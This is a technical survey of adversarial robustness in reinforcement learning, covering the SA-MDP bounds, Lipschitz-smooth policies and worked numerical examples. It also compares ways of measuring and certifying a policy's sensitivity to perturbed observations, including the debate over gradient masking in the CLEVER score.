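Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ with true observations, and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ the expected return from the same state under the strongest adversary. Theorem 5 of the SA-MDP paper is

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

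The right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state. The constant $\alpha$ depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, so training can lower the bound only by making the policy less sensitive.

Bukharin and colleagues call a policy $L$-smooth if, for every pair of states,

$$\|\pi(\cdot|s)-\pi(\cdot|s')\|_1\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

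The norm on the left adds up the absolute changes in all the action probabilities, so it is twice the total variation distance. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and no perturbation is larger than $\epsilon$, their Theorem 3.3 gives

$$\big|V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Neither theorem requires a smooth environment, so rewards may change abruptly and a single wrong action may be disastrous. The theorems cover only changes to observations, however. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a smooth policy offers no guarantee against changes to the dynamics.

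The proof of Theorem 3.3 adds up small differences over time:

1. A perturbed observation changes the action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total. It affects the environment only through the action, so the probabilities of the possible next states also change by at most $L\epsilon$.
2. Each further step adds at most another $L\epsilon$. After $t$ steps, the probabilities of being in the various states differ by at most $tL\epsilon$.
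3. The expected reward at step $t$ changes by at most $tL\epsilon$ because the agent may be in a different state, and by at most $L\epsilon$ because it may act differently in the same state.
4. Discounting these amounts and summing them over all steps gives $\gamma L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the first effect and $L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for the second.

The exact total is $L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Bukharin and colleagues round each part up to that amount, which gives the factor of 2 in their bound.

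Zhang and colleagues took an equivalent sum from earlier work on constrained policy optimisation but counted the second effect only once instead of at every step. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the constant to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\max|R|=1$, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. The corrected bound agrees with the exact total in the other proof, since an $\ell_1$ change of $L\epsilon$ is a total variation distance of $L\epsilon/2$.

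### What the bounds certify in numbers

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200. The bound of Bukharin and colleagues is then $20{,}000\,L\epsilon$, which is below 200 only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01. In general, the threshold for $L\epsilon$ is $1-\gamma$, which is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.001 at $\gamma=0.999$.

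The corrected SA-MDP bound has the same threshold, but applied to the total variation distance. In Pong, a perturbation that moves a tenth of the probability from "up" to "down" gives a distance of 0.1 and a bound of 2,000, ten times the largest possible loss. For a Gaussian policy such as Walker2d's, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to moving the mean action by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. For a DQN, the distance is always 0 or 1. If no perturbation changes its action in any state, the return is unaffected; otherwise the bound is 20,000.

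An invented example shows why a general bound has to be this large. An agent receives a reward of +1 per step while a machine runs. One wrong action breaks the machine, and the reward is −1 at that step and every later step. With true observations the agent never takes that action, but under attack it does so with probability $p$ at each step. In a second task, the reward is +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, and neither action affects later steps.

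| Probability of a wrong action per step | Corrected bound | Return lost, machine that breaks | Return lost, forgiving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 | 20 |

For small $p$ the machine loses almost the full amount the bound allows. At $p=0.00001$ the loss is 0.1998, which confirms the correction because the original constant allows only 0.1980. In the forgiving task, the loss is about a hundredth of the bound at every $p$. A policy's sensitivity is the same in both tasks, so any formula that uses only sensitivity, the discount factor and the size of the rewards gives the same value for both.

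Taking the maximum over all states loosens the bound further. Andam and colleagues proved that the maximum can be replaced by an average over the states the unattacked policy visits, with later visits discounted. Suppose the worst perturbation produces a distance of 0.5 in 1% of those states, weighted by the same discount, and 0 in the rest. The bound is then 10,000 with the maximum and 100 with the average. A training penalty estimates this same average.

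Total variation is uninformative for deterministic policies with continuous actions. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, replace it with the ordinary distance between actions. The price is an assumption about the environment: rewards and next-state probabilities must also change gradually with the action, at rates of at most $L_r$ and $L_P$. For small perturbations and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the lost return is then at most the change in action times

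$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, returns span 100. If both rates are 1, the multiplier is 10,000, so the action must change by less than 0.01 for the bound to stay below that span. If $L_P$ is 0.01 instead, the multiplier falls to 199 and the limit on the action change rises to about 0.5. *CMR* (2026), which concerns walking humanoid robots, gives a bound that also grows in proportion to the policy's Jacobian and the noise, but its multiplier can grow exponentially with episode length.

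These theorems give a good reason to lower sensitivity, but they seldom certify a useful amount of return for a real agent. Certificates for return tend to use a different method. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent acts on observations with added Gaussian noise, so the adversary can only move the centre of a known distribution. The analysis bounds the effect of that shift on whole trajectories instead of adding up a worst case at each step.

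### Sensitive policies that lose nothing

The bounds run in one direction only, and a sensitive policy may be perfectly robust. An exact formula for the lost return shows why. Wu and colleagues use it under the name of the performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford (2002). Applied to an attack, it is

$$V_\pi(s_0)-\tilde V_\pi(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s)-Q_\pi(s,\hat a)\big].$$

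The average runs over the states $s$ that the attacked agent visits, with later visits discounted, and $\hat a$ is the action it takes there. $Q_\pi(s,\hat a)$ is the return from taking that action once and then following the policy on true observations. The difference in the brackets is therefore the return lost through one wrong action. This loss is 200 on the machine and 2 in the forgiving task. If it is zero in every state the attacked agent visits, the attack does not lower the return, however much it changes the actions.

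*Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao et al., 2022) gives the simplest case. Suppose two actions are equally good in every state, and a policy takes one of them in half the states and the other in the rest. Noise in the observations then changes which action the agent takes but does not change the return. The total variation distance can be 1 here, so the SA-MDP bound is 20,000 although the true loss is 0.

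Wu and colleagues state that a large Lipschitz constant does not necessarily make a policy fragile. Their certificate uses the global constant, which can be large because of a single steep place in the state space, even if the agent never goes there. They use it because finding the local constant at every state would take too much computation.

Forcing the global Lipschitz constant down can also make a policy less accurate. Wu and colleagues study behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the expert's actions change quickly from one state to the next, a network under a strict Lipschitz limit cannot copy them accurately. The worst-case gap between the expert's return and the copy's return under attack is the sum of the copying error and the certified loss, so tightening the limit lowers the certified loss but may raise the copying error.

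### Policies that lose nothing to noise

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also asked which policies lose nothing at all to noise. In their model, a sensor reports state $y$ with probability $T(y|x)$ when the true state is $x$. The agent then behaves as if it followed an averaged policy,

$$\langle\pi,T\rangle(x,u)=\sum_y T(y|x)\,\pi(y,u),$$

where $\pi(y,u)$ is the probability of action $u$ after observing $y$. They call a policy maximally robust if its expected return under $\langle\pi,T\rangle$ is no lower than under $\pi$. Their Inclusion Theorem puts four sets of policies inside one another:

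$$\text{constant}\;\subseteq\;\text{fixed points}\;\subseteq\;\text{zero disadvantage}\;\subseteq\;\text{maximally robust}.$$

A constant policy ignores its observations, which makes it perfectly robust and usually useless.

A fixed point is a policy that the averaging leaves unchanged. Suppose the sensor confuses state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, but never confuses a state in one pair with a state in the other. A policy that goes left in states 1 and 2 and right in states 3 and 4 is a fixed point. A sensitivity figure that compared states 2 and 3 would make this policy look fragile because its actions there differ, even though the sensor never confuses those two states.

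A policy with zero disadvantage may change its actions under noise, but in every state the changed actions are worth as much on average as the original ones. The example with two equally good actions is such a case. Noise may even make a maximally robust policy choose worse actions in states that the agent never reaches.

A corollary of the theorem covers environments in which the agent keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows. For any such environment and any noise, one reward function makes every policy maximally robust, and another makes only the fixed points maximally robust. A policy that is not a fixed point can therefore be maximally robust under one reward function and less robust under another, even though its sensitivity is the same.

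The theorem treats the noise as fixed, while an adversary chooses its perturbations after studying the policy. A policy that is a fixed point under one pattern of noise may not be one under another. In the example with two pairs, the policy is still safe against an adversary who can only swap states within a pair. If the adversary can make any state look like any other, only a constant policy is guaranteed to keep the same action probabilities under every perturbation.

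### When no policy is best from every state

The three-state example from Zhang and colleagues has an adversary of that kind. The states form a ring, and the agent can either stay in its current state or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or state 3, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100.

| Policy | Attacked return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
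|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' results, and the last follows from the same rules.

Theorem 3 of the SA-MDP paper follows from the table. Random choice earns 50 from every state, and no deterministic policy matches that, whereas in an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

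Theorem 4 is stronger. It shows that an optimal robust policy, meaning one at least as good as every other policy from every state, may not exist. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay where it is. If any observation gave it some chance of moving on, the adversary would show it that observation there. So the policy has to stay whatever it observes, which earns 0 from state 1, where choosing at random earns 50. A designer has to decide which starting states matter more.

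Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent with memory could avoid this conflict. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to prove that it cannot. The paper also proves that a best robust policy exists if the probabilities of the starting states are fixed in advance and there are finitely many states, actions and observations, though the policy may need to remember past observations. So Theorem 4 does not show that robust training lacks a well-defined goal under these conditions.

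The example also doesn't show how much return a policy loses by being robust to small perturbations. Its adversary can make any state look like any other, which a change of one grey level per pixel in Pong cannot do.

### The cost in smooth environments

Bukharin and colleagues proved that if the environment is smooth, some smooth policy is close to optimal. They call an environment $(L_r,L_P)$-smooth if, for a fixed action, the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of change in the state and the next-state probabilities change by at most $L_P$ in the $\ell_1$ norm. The optimal action values $Q^*(s,a)$ then change by at most $L_Q=L_r+\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$ per unit of change in the state.

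The optimal policy may still jump from one action to another, but in a smooth environment it does so where the two are about equally good. Bukharin and colleagues replace the jump with a softmax of the optimal values, which mixes actions of similar value and rarely picks a much worse one. For any tolerance $\tau>0$, their Theorem 3.2 guarantees a policy that loses at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in return and is $L$-smooth with

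$$L=\frac{|A|\,\ln|A|\;L_Q}{\tau},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

This proves that such a policy exists, but the guarantee can be limited to very small attack budgets. For example, with three actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_r=L_P=0.1$, $L_Q$ is 10. With $\tau=0.1$, the smooth policy loses at most 20 of the 200 points between the lowest and highest possible returns, and $L$ is about 330. Theorem 3.3 then bounds its loss under attack below 200 only for budgets under 0.00003.

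A direct calculation gives a much better guarantee for the ordinary optimal policy, jumps included. If the agent sees $\hat s$ instead of $s$, it takes the action that is best at $\hat s$. The value of every action differs by at most $L_Q\epsilon$ between the two states, so this action is at most $2L_Q\epsilon$ worse at $s$ than the best one. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is at most

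$$\frac{2L_Q\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the same example, that is $2{,}000\,\epsilon$, or 20 points at a budget of 0.01, even if the policy's Lipschitz constant is infinite. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) gives a related result for noisy observations. If an agent feeds its latest observation into the policy designed for exact states, its shortfall from the best possible policy under that noise grows at most in proportion to the noise radius.

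However, smoothness is a strong assumption. Bukharin and colleagues point to LunarLander, where the reward is smooth while the craft is in the air but jumps when it lands or crashes. They argue that such environments are smooth in most states, so preferring smooth policies should do little harm. They also argue that when a non-smooth environment makes the optimal policy non-smooth, that policy is usually not robust either, and a smoother one may earn more under perturbation. Both arguments are reasons to try the method, but neither provides a bound.

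Their definition also excludes deterministic simulators, including MuJoCo, which runs Walker2d and which they name as a natural example of smooth physics. In a deterministic simulator, two nearby states lead with certainty to two different next states. The $\ell_1$ distance between those outcomes is 2, its maximum, however close the states are, so no finite $L_P$ exists. The bound of Wu and colleagues for deterministic policies has the same problem.

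*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a deterministic simulator, this is simply the distance between the two next states. A policy's expected return then changes smoothly with the state if rewards do and

$$\gamma\,(L^s_P+L_\pi L^a_P)<1,$$

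where $L^s_P$ and $L^a_P$ limit how fast the next state changes with the current state and the action, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the action changes with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L^s_P=0.9$ and $L^a_P=0.1$, the condition holds for any $L_\pi$ below about 1.1. It fails for every policy if small differences in the state grow by more than about 1% a step on their own, as the tilt of a falling pole does. A controller that keeps the pole upright may in fact be safe, but the condition adds the two effects together and gives no credit for an action that counteracts the fall.

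### When perturbations leave the best action unchanged

The most optimistic result about whether robustness reduces return comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. They assume that no allowed perturbation turns a state into one with a different best action. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy from every state, so robustness need not reduce return.

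The extended version, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, builds the assumption into the decision process. The adversary may only choose from the intrinsic neighbourhood

$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\}.$$

They call the result an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP). Under this restriction on the adversary, the two optima coincide. The optimal policy takes the same action at $\hat s$ as at $s$, so it keeps its full return under attack. No other policy can do better, because the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged.

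The guarantee therefore depends on how often real perturbations stay inside $B^*(s)$. Li and colleagues proved that every state where a perturbation can leave this set lies within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a point where $Q^*$ is discontinuous and the best action changes. They consider such states rare and estimate their volume at about $\epsilon^d$ in a $d$-dimensional state space.

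That estimate applies to isolated points. But if $Q^*$ is continuous and the best action differs between two neighboring regions, a surface of ties must separate them. The volume within $\epsilon$ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. In a cube with sides of length 1 and a flat boundary through the middle, $\epsilon = 0.05$ puts 10% of the states within reach of the boundary, whatever the dimension. An agent may also spend much of its time near the boundary. For example, an agent that balances a pole by pushing left or right is close to the switch between the two actions whenever it balances the pole well.

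In the exceptions near a tie in a smooth environment, the wrong action lowers the return by at most $2L_Q\epsilon$. In those near a jump in $Q^*$, such as the edge of a cliff or the last moment at which a paddle can still reach the ball, it can lose the whole episode.

The assumption is most plausible for a game such as Pong, where a change of one grey level does not move the ball, so the best move stays the same. It is least plausible for coarse sensors, whose error may be as large as the distance between situations that call for different actions. It also fits continuous control poorly. The theory assumes a finite set of actions, and if the best torque varies gradually with the robot's posture, almost any error in the measured posture changes the best torque slightly. The three-state example violates the assumption because the adversary can always show a state with a different best action.

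In Theorem 10 of the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why ordinary DQNs are fragile even though the optimal policy is so robust. Training brings a network's scores close to $Q^*$ on average, but they constructed a task in which a small average error does not ensure robustness. However small that error is, the scores can pick a wrong action in only a tiny share of states, yet every state is within $\epsilon$ of one of them. If the largest error is small, and not just the average, only states near the true boundary between actions remain open to attack.

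For example, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the same action is best everywhere. The network's scores are right except on 100 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.00001 wide, where another action scores highest. The network is then wrong in 0.1% of states, and without an adversary it would rarely lose anything. But the spikes are 0.01 apart, so an adversary with a budget of 0.005 can reach one from any state.

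The spikes are places of extreme sensitivity that the optimal policy does not need. Smoothness regularisation can remove them without lowering the natural return if its search finds them. Even when a policy that is both optimal and robust exists in theory, training may fail to find it.

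## How input sensitivity is defined and computed

The theorems above express sensitivity as a total variation distance, a distance between two actions, or a Lipschitz constant. Experimenters use several other measures, and these can give values that differ by orders of magnitude for the same policy. A value means little unless the reader knows which output it describes, which norms measure changes in the input and output, and at which states it was measured.

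### Units

Suppose a controller sets torque to $3x+0.5v$, where $x$ is position in metres and $v$ is speed in metres per second. The gradient is $(3, 0.5)$, which has length 3.04. If an engineer switches the position sensor to centimetres and adjusts the weight to match, the rule becomes $0.03x+0.5v$. The controller still applies the same torque in every situation, but the length of its gradient falls to 0.50, and speed now appears to matter more than position.

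The perturbation budget has to change with the unit. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 on both inputs, an adversary can move the torque of the first version by 0.175. In the second version, the same budget allows a position error of only half a millimetre, and the adversary can move the torque by 0.027. Allowing errors of 5 centimetres in position and 0.05 metres per second in velocity restores the original 0.175.

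Normalising the readings, as Zhang and colleagues did on Walker2d, expresses each error relative to how much that reading usually varies, so the choice of units no longer matters. But if each agent's normalisation comes from its own training data, the same perturbation budget can correspond to different physical errors in different agents.

### The slope at one observation

The cheapest measure is the input-gradient norm. For any single number $g(s)$ that the network computes, such as the score of the chosen action, it is

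$$\|\nabla g(s)\|_*.$$

Computing the input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Its size should be measured in the dual of the norm that limits the adversary. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the general rule that for perturbations limited in $\ell_p$ norm, the gradient is measured in $\ell_q$ norm, where $1/p+1/q=1$.

For several outputs at once, the usual measures are two norms of the Jacobian:

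$$\|J\|_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2},\qquad \|J\|_2=\max_{\|v\|_2=1}\|Jv\|_2.$$

The spectral norm $\|J\|_2$ is the largest output change per unit of input change in any direction, so it measures the effect of a worst-case adversarial perturbation. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ measures the effect of random noise. To first order, a random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the output by about $\epsilon\|J\|_F/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a Pong agent with three output scores and 28,224 inputs, this change is at most about 1% of the change caused by the worst perturbation of the same length.

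Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. The power method can compute the spectral norm using only products with $J$ and $J^\top$, so it doesn't need the full matrix. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, pointed out that automatic differentiation can supply these products. For a linear layer $f$ with weight matrix $M$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(v)-f(0)\|_2^2$ is $M^\top Mv$, which is the product each iteration uses. If the method stops early, it underestimates the norm.

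A slope can overestimate or underestimate how much a policy's output can change within a perturbation budget. Suppose the policy outputs a torque of $\tanh(10s)$, which levels off at −1 and +1, and an adversary can shift the observation $s$ by up to 0.5. At $s=0$ the slope is 10, which implies a change of 5, but the torque can change by at most 1 from there. At $s=0.5$ the slope is about 0.002, which implies a change of about 0.001, but shifting $s$ to 0 changes the torque by about 1.

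### The steepest slope in a region

A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region $X$ of inputs instead of one point. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define it for any pair of norms:

$$L(f,X)=\sup_{s\neq s'\in X}\frac{\|f(s)-f(s')\|_{\text{out}}}{\|s-s'\|_{\text{in}}}.$$

The Lipschitz constant over a set of inputs $X$ is local if $X$ is a small ball around one observation and global if $X$ contains every input. It provably equals the largest operator norm of the Jacobian anywhere in $X$.

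At the corners of a ReLU network, where the slope jumps, the theorem uses the Jacobians on either side and their averages. Software can return the wrong slope where a ReLU's input is zero. For example, the function $2x-\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns 2 at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis showed that almost no choice of weights leads to this problem.

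The simplest way to estimate the constant is to search for a pair of inputs with a high ratio. Barbara and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for

$$\underline{L}=\max_{s\in X,\ \|v\|_2\le\epsilon}\frac{\|f(s+v)-f(s)\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

Each search step takes about as much compute as a PGD step, and the search usually needs many steps from several starting points. Any pair it finds gives a lower bound on the constant, so the search may underestimate it.

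In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) used a weaker search to test whether training agents on blends of two game frames made the policy smoother. They sampled a million pairs of observations and found a lower maximum ratio than for standard PPO. But two random frames usually lie far apart, and a network's output can change sharply over short distances even if it differs little between distant frames. They also measured the network's internal representation of each frame instead of its action probabilities, and later layers can amplify or cancel a change in that representation.

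### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact global Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so the Jacobian has the form $W_2DW_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each that is off. For a fixed input direction, the squared output change is a convex quadratic function of these on/off switches. Maximising such a function over the switches is known to be NP-hard, and Scaman and Virmaux chose the weights so that computing the Lipschitz constant would solve that problem. With 20 hidden units, a computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations, but with 100 units there are about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check.

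Even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Jordan and Dimakis proved that for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their own method, LipMIP, turns each switch into a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem. It finds the exact local constant but takes exponential time in the worst case. If stopped early, it still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to scale to the largest image classifiers and recommend it partly as a check on faster estimates.

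### Upper bounds and tightness

The standard upper bound on the global constant multiplies the spectral norms of the layers:

$$\overline L=\prod_k\|W_k\|_2.$$

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant for ReLU, tanh and other activations whose slope never exceeds 1. Computing this bound requires no data, only one run of the power method per layer.

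The bound is often much too high because it is reached only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer amplified most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together cannot stretch any input by a factor of more than 1. Scaman and Virmaux analysed networks in which each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random. In these networks, each activation layer makes the bound too large by a factor of about $\pi$, so with five weight layers and four activation layers the bound is about 100 times too high.

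Tighter bounds take more computation. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) represents the activations by constraints that all their possible slopes satisfy, then solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the resulting bounds were nearly equal to the true Lipschitz constant.

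Tightness is the ratio $\underline L/\overline L$ of the lower estimate to the upper bound. The true constant lies between the two, so a tightness near 1 means that both are close to it. A low value may mean that the upper bound is loose, that the search failed, or both.

Barbara and colleagues used gradient ascent to find lower estimates of sensitivity for Pong policies with guaranteed upper bounds. Some networks used spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. With an upper bound of 5, these had a lower estimate of 1.14 and a tightness (lower estimate divided by upper bound) of 0.23. Networks built with the newer Sandwich layer had a lower estimate of 4.16 and a tightness of 0.83 at the same bound. When they raised the upper bound to 100, the Sandwich networks' tightness fell to 0.43. An unconstrained network had a lower estimate of 738.

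Ranking networks by their upper bounds can give the wrong order. A spectrally normalised network with a bound of 20 had a lower estimate of 6.05, while a Sandwich network with a bound of 10 had 6.90.

### Action margin over Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant alone does not determine how easily an adversary can change a DQN's action. Multiplying all of the network's scores by ten also multiplies the Jacobian and every Lipschitz constant by ten, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring action still acts the same in every state. (An agent that samples actions from a softmax of the scores would become less random.) Likewise, adding the same state-dependent number to all scores changes the Jacobian but not the actions.

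What matters is the score gap $m_a(s)=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$ between the best action $a^*$ and each alternative $a$. Let $L_a$ be the Lipschitz constant of this gap within distance $R$ of $s$. A perturbation of size $\|\delta\|\le R$ lowers the gap by at most $L_a\|\delta\|$, so no perturbation can put $a$ ahead of $a^*$ if its size is below

$$\min\Big(\frac{m_a(s)}{L_a},\,R\Big).$$

The safe radius for an action is the smallest ratio of margin to constant over all alternative actions. With two actions, a margin of 1 and a constant of 20 give a radius of 0.05. Multiplying both by ten leaves the radius unchanged.

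An upper bound on $L_a$ gives a radius that is too small but safe, while an underestimate gives a radius that may be too large, so an attack may succeed inside it.

The formula charges the steepest slope in the ball for the entire distance, which is wasteful if the slope at $s$ itself is gentle. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derived an alternative for smooth networks. If the slope at $s$ is $b$ and the curvature nowhere exceeds $c$, the gap falls by at most $b\epsilon+\tfrac12c\epsilon^2$, and the radius is

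$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2c\,m_a(s)}}{c}.$$

With a margin of 1, a slope of 5 and a curvature limit of 100, the second formula gives a radius of 0.1, while the first gives at most 0.078. In practice, the curvature also has to be estimated. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the second formula gave the larger radius for 82% of images when the alternative was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class.

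### Changes within the perturbation budget

Instead of measuring slopes, an experimenter can measure the largest change that the budget allows:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2.$$

The second form is for deterministic policies. Both forms measure, on a trained policy, the quantities that smoothness regularisation penalises. They include curvature and use the same budget as the attack. Langevin search gives a lower estimate and takes several forward and backward passes per state. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound and, according to Zhang and colleagues, takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the change at a single point.

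For Gaussian policies, KL divergence measures the change in the mean action relative to the policy's randomness. A policy can therefore lower its KL divergence by acting more randomly, without responding any less to its observations. SA-PPO also minimises this divergence directly, so a low value after SA-PPO training mainly confirms that the training achieved its objective. A measure that the training did not target gives stronger evidence of reduced sensitivity.

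For policies with discrete actions, there are two simpler counts. The share of actions flipped is the fraction of states in which an attack finds a perturbation that changes the action. The share of actions certified is the fraction in which a proof, usually from convex relaxation, rules out any such perturbation. The first costs one attack per state, and the second one bound computation. Together they bracket the true figure:

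$$\text{certified share}\;\le\;\text{share that no attack can change}\;\le\;1-\text{flipped share}.$$

The gap between the bounds given by an attack and by a relaxation can be wide. Zhang and colleagues trained one DQN for Pong with a PGD penalty and another with a convex-relaxation penalty, and both scored a perfect 21 under a ten-step attack. The relaxation could certify every action of the second agent but none of the first agent's. It also certified no action of a standard DQN, which lost 21–0 under the same attack. An agent with no certified actions may therefore withstand the attack or lose every point.

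In RoadRunner, another Atari game, the relaxation certified 47.5% of the actions of the agent trained with it. That agent scored about 44,600 without an attack and about 44,700 under a 50-step attack. Either the attack did not change the uncertified actions, or the changes did not lower the score.

If 100% of the actions in an episode are certified, an attack cannot change any of them, so the agent goes through the same states and its score is certain. A certified share of 99% does not give this guarantee, because a single uncertified action may change and lead to states that have no certificate.

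All these measures give one number per state, so the experimenter has to combine the numbers across states. An average can hide a few dangerous states, while a maximum may describe a single state that rarely occurs. If two agents are compared on the states that each one visits, the result reflects differences in the states as well as in the policies.

### Gradient masking

Any measure that relies on gradients can fail when they carry no useful information, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, a policy might move left when its input is below 0.02 and right otherwise. At and around an input of 0, the gradient is zero, so the gradient norm is also zero and gradient ascent has no direction to follow. A sensitivity of zero is correct for a budget of 0.01 but wrong for a budget of 0.05, because an adversary can then push the input past 0.02 and change the action.

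Random sampling easily finds the step at 0.02 when there is one input, because 30% of the points between −0.05 and 0.05 lie beyond it. With many inputs, random sampling fails. Suppose the action flips when the average of Pong's 28,224 inputs rises by 0.02. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.05 can flip the action by brightening every pixel by 0.02. A tester who changes each pixel by a random amount in the same range will usually miss the flip, because the changes mostly cancel and the average typically moves by less than 0.0002.

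The best-known dispute about masking concerns CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). CLEVER estimates the safe radius from the margin and the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope near the input. To estimate the constant, it computes gradient norms at many random points around the input, keeps the largest from each batch and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper limit, and the fitted limit is the estimate. Weng and colleagues used 100 batches of 200 points for their CIFAR-10 classifier, or 20,000 gradients for each image and alternative class.

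Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one. His counterexample is any fragile network whose input is first rounded to one of 255 levels per unit. The rounding barely changes the network's behavior, but it makes the gradient zero at nearly every point. All the gradients CLEVER samples would then be zero, and its score would indicate perfect robustness.

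A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it is arguably outside CLEVER's intended scope. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with short, steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps raises the true Lipschitz constant and makes a random sample less likely to land on a ramp. CLEVER does not detect this failure, and Goodfellow added that rounding inside a computer can cause it without a staircase, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero.

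Weng and colleagues replied in October 2018 that CLEVER uses the network's raw output scores, which do not saturate, and that its random samples are likely to escape small flat regions. For staircases they used backward pass differentiable approximation, a known technique that applies the rounding when computing the network's output but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient. They tested this on a large image classifier by adding either rounding to 3 bits per colour channel or JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the alternative, the average score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG, so masking did not inflate the score.

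The reply handles staircases that the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that a tester with this knowledge might get reasonable estimates, and his concern about undetected failures remains. The corrected score also measures something slightly different, because it treats rounding as the identity and so ignores the fact that rounding absorbs some small perturbations.

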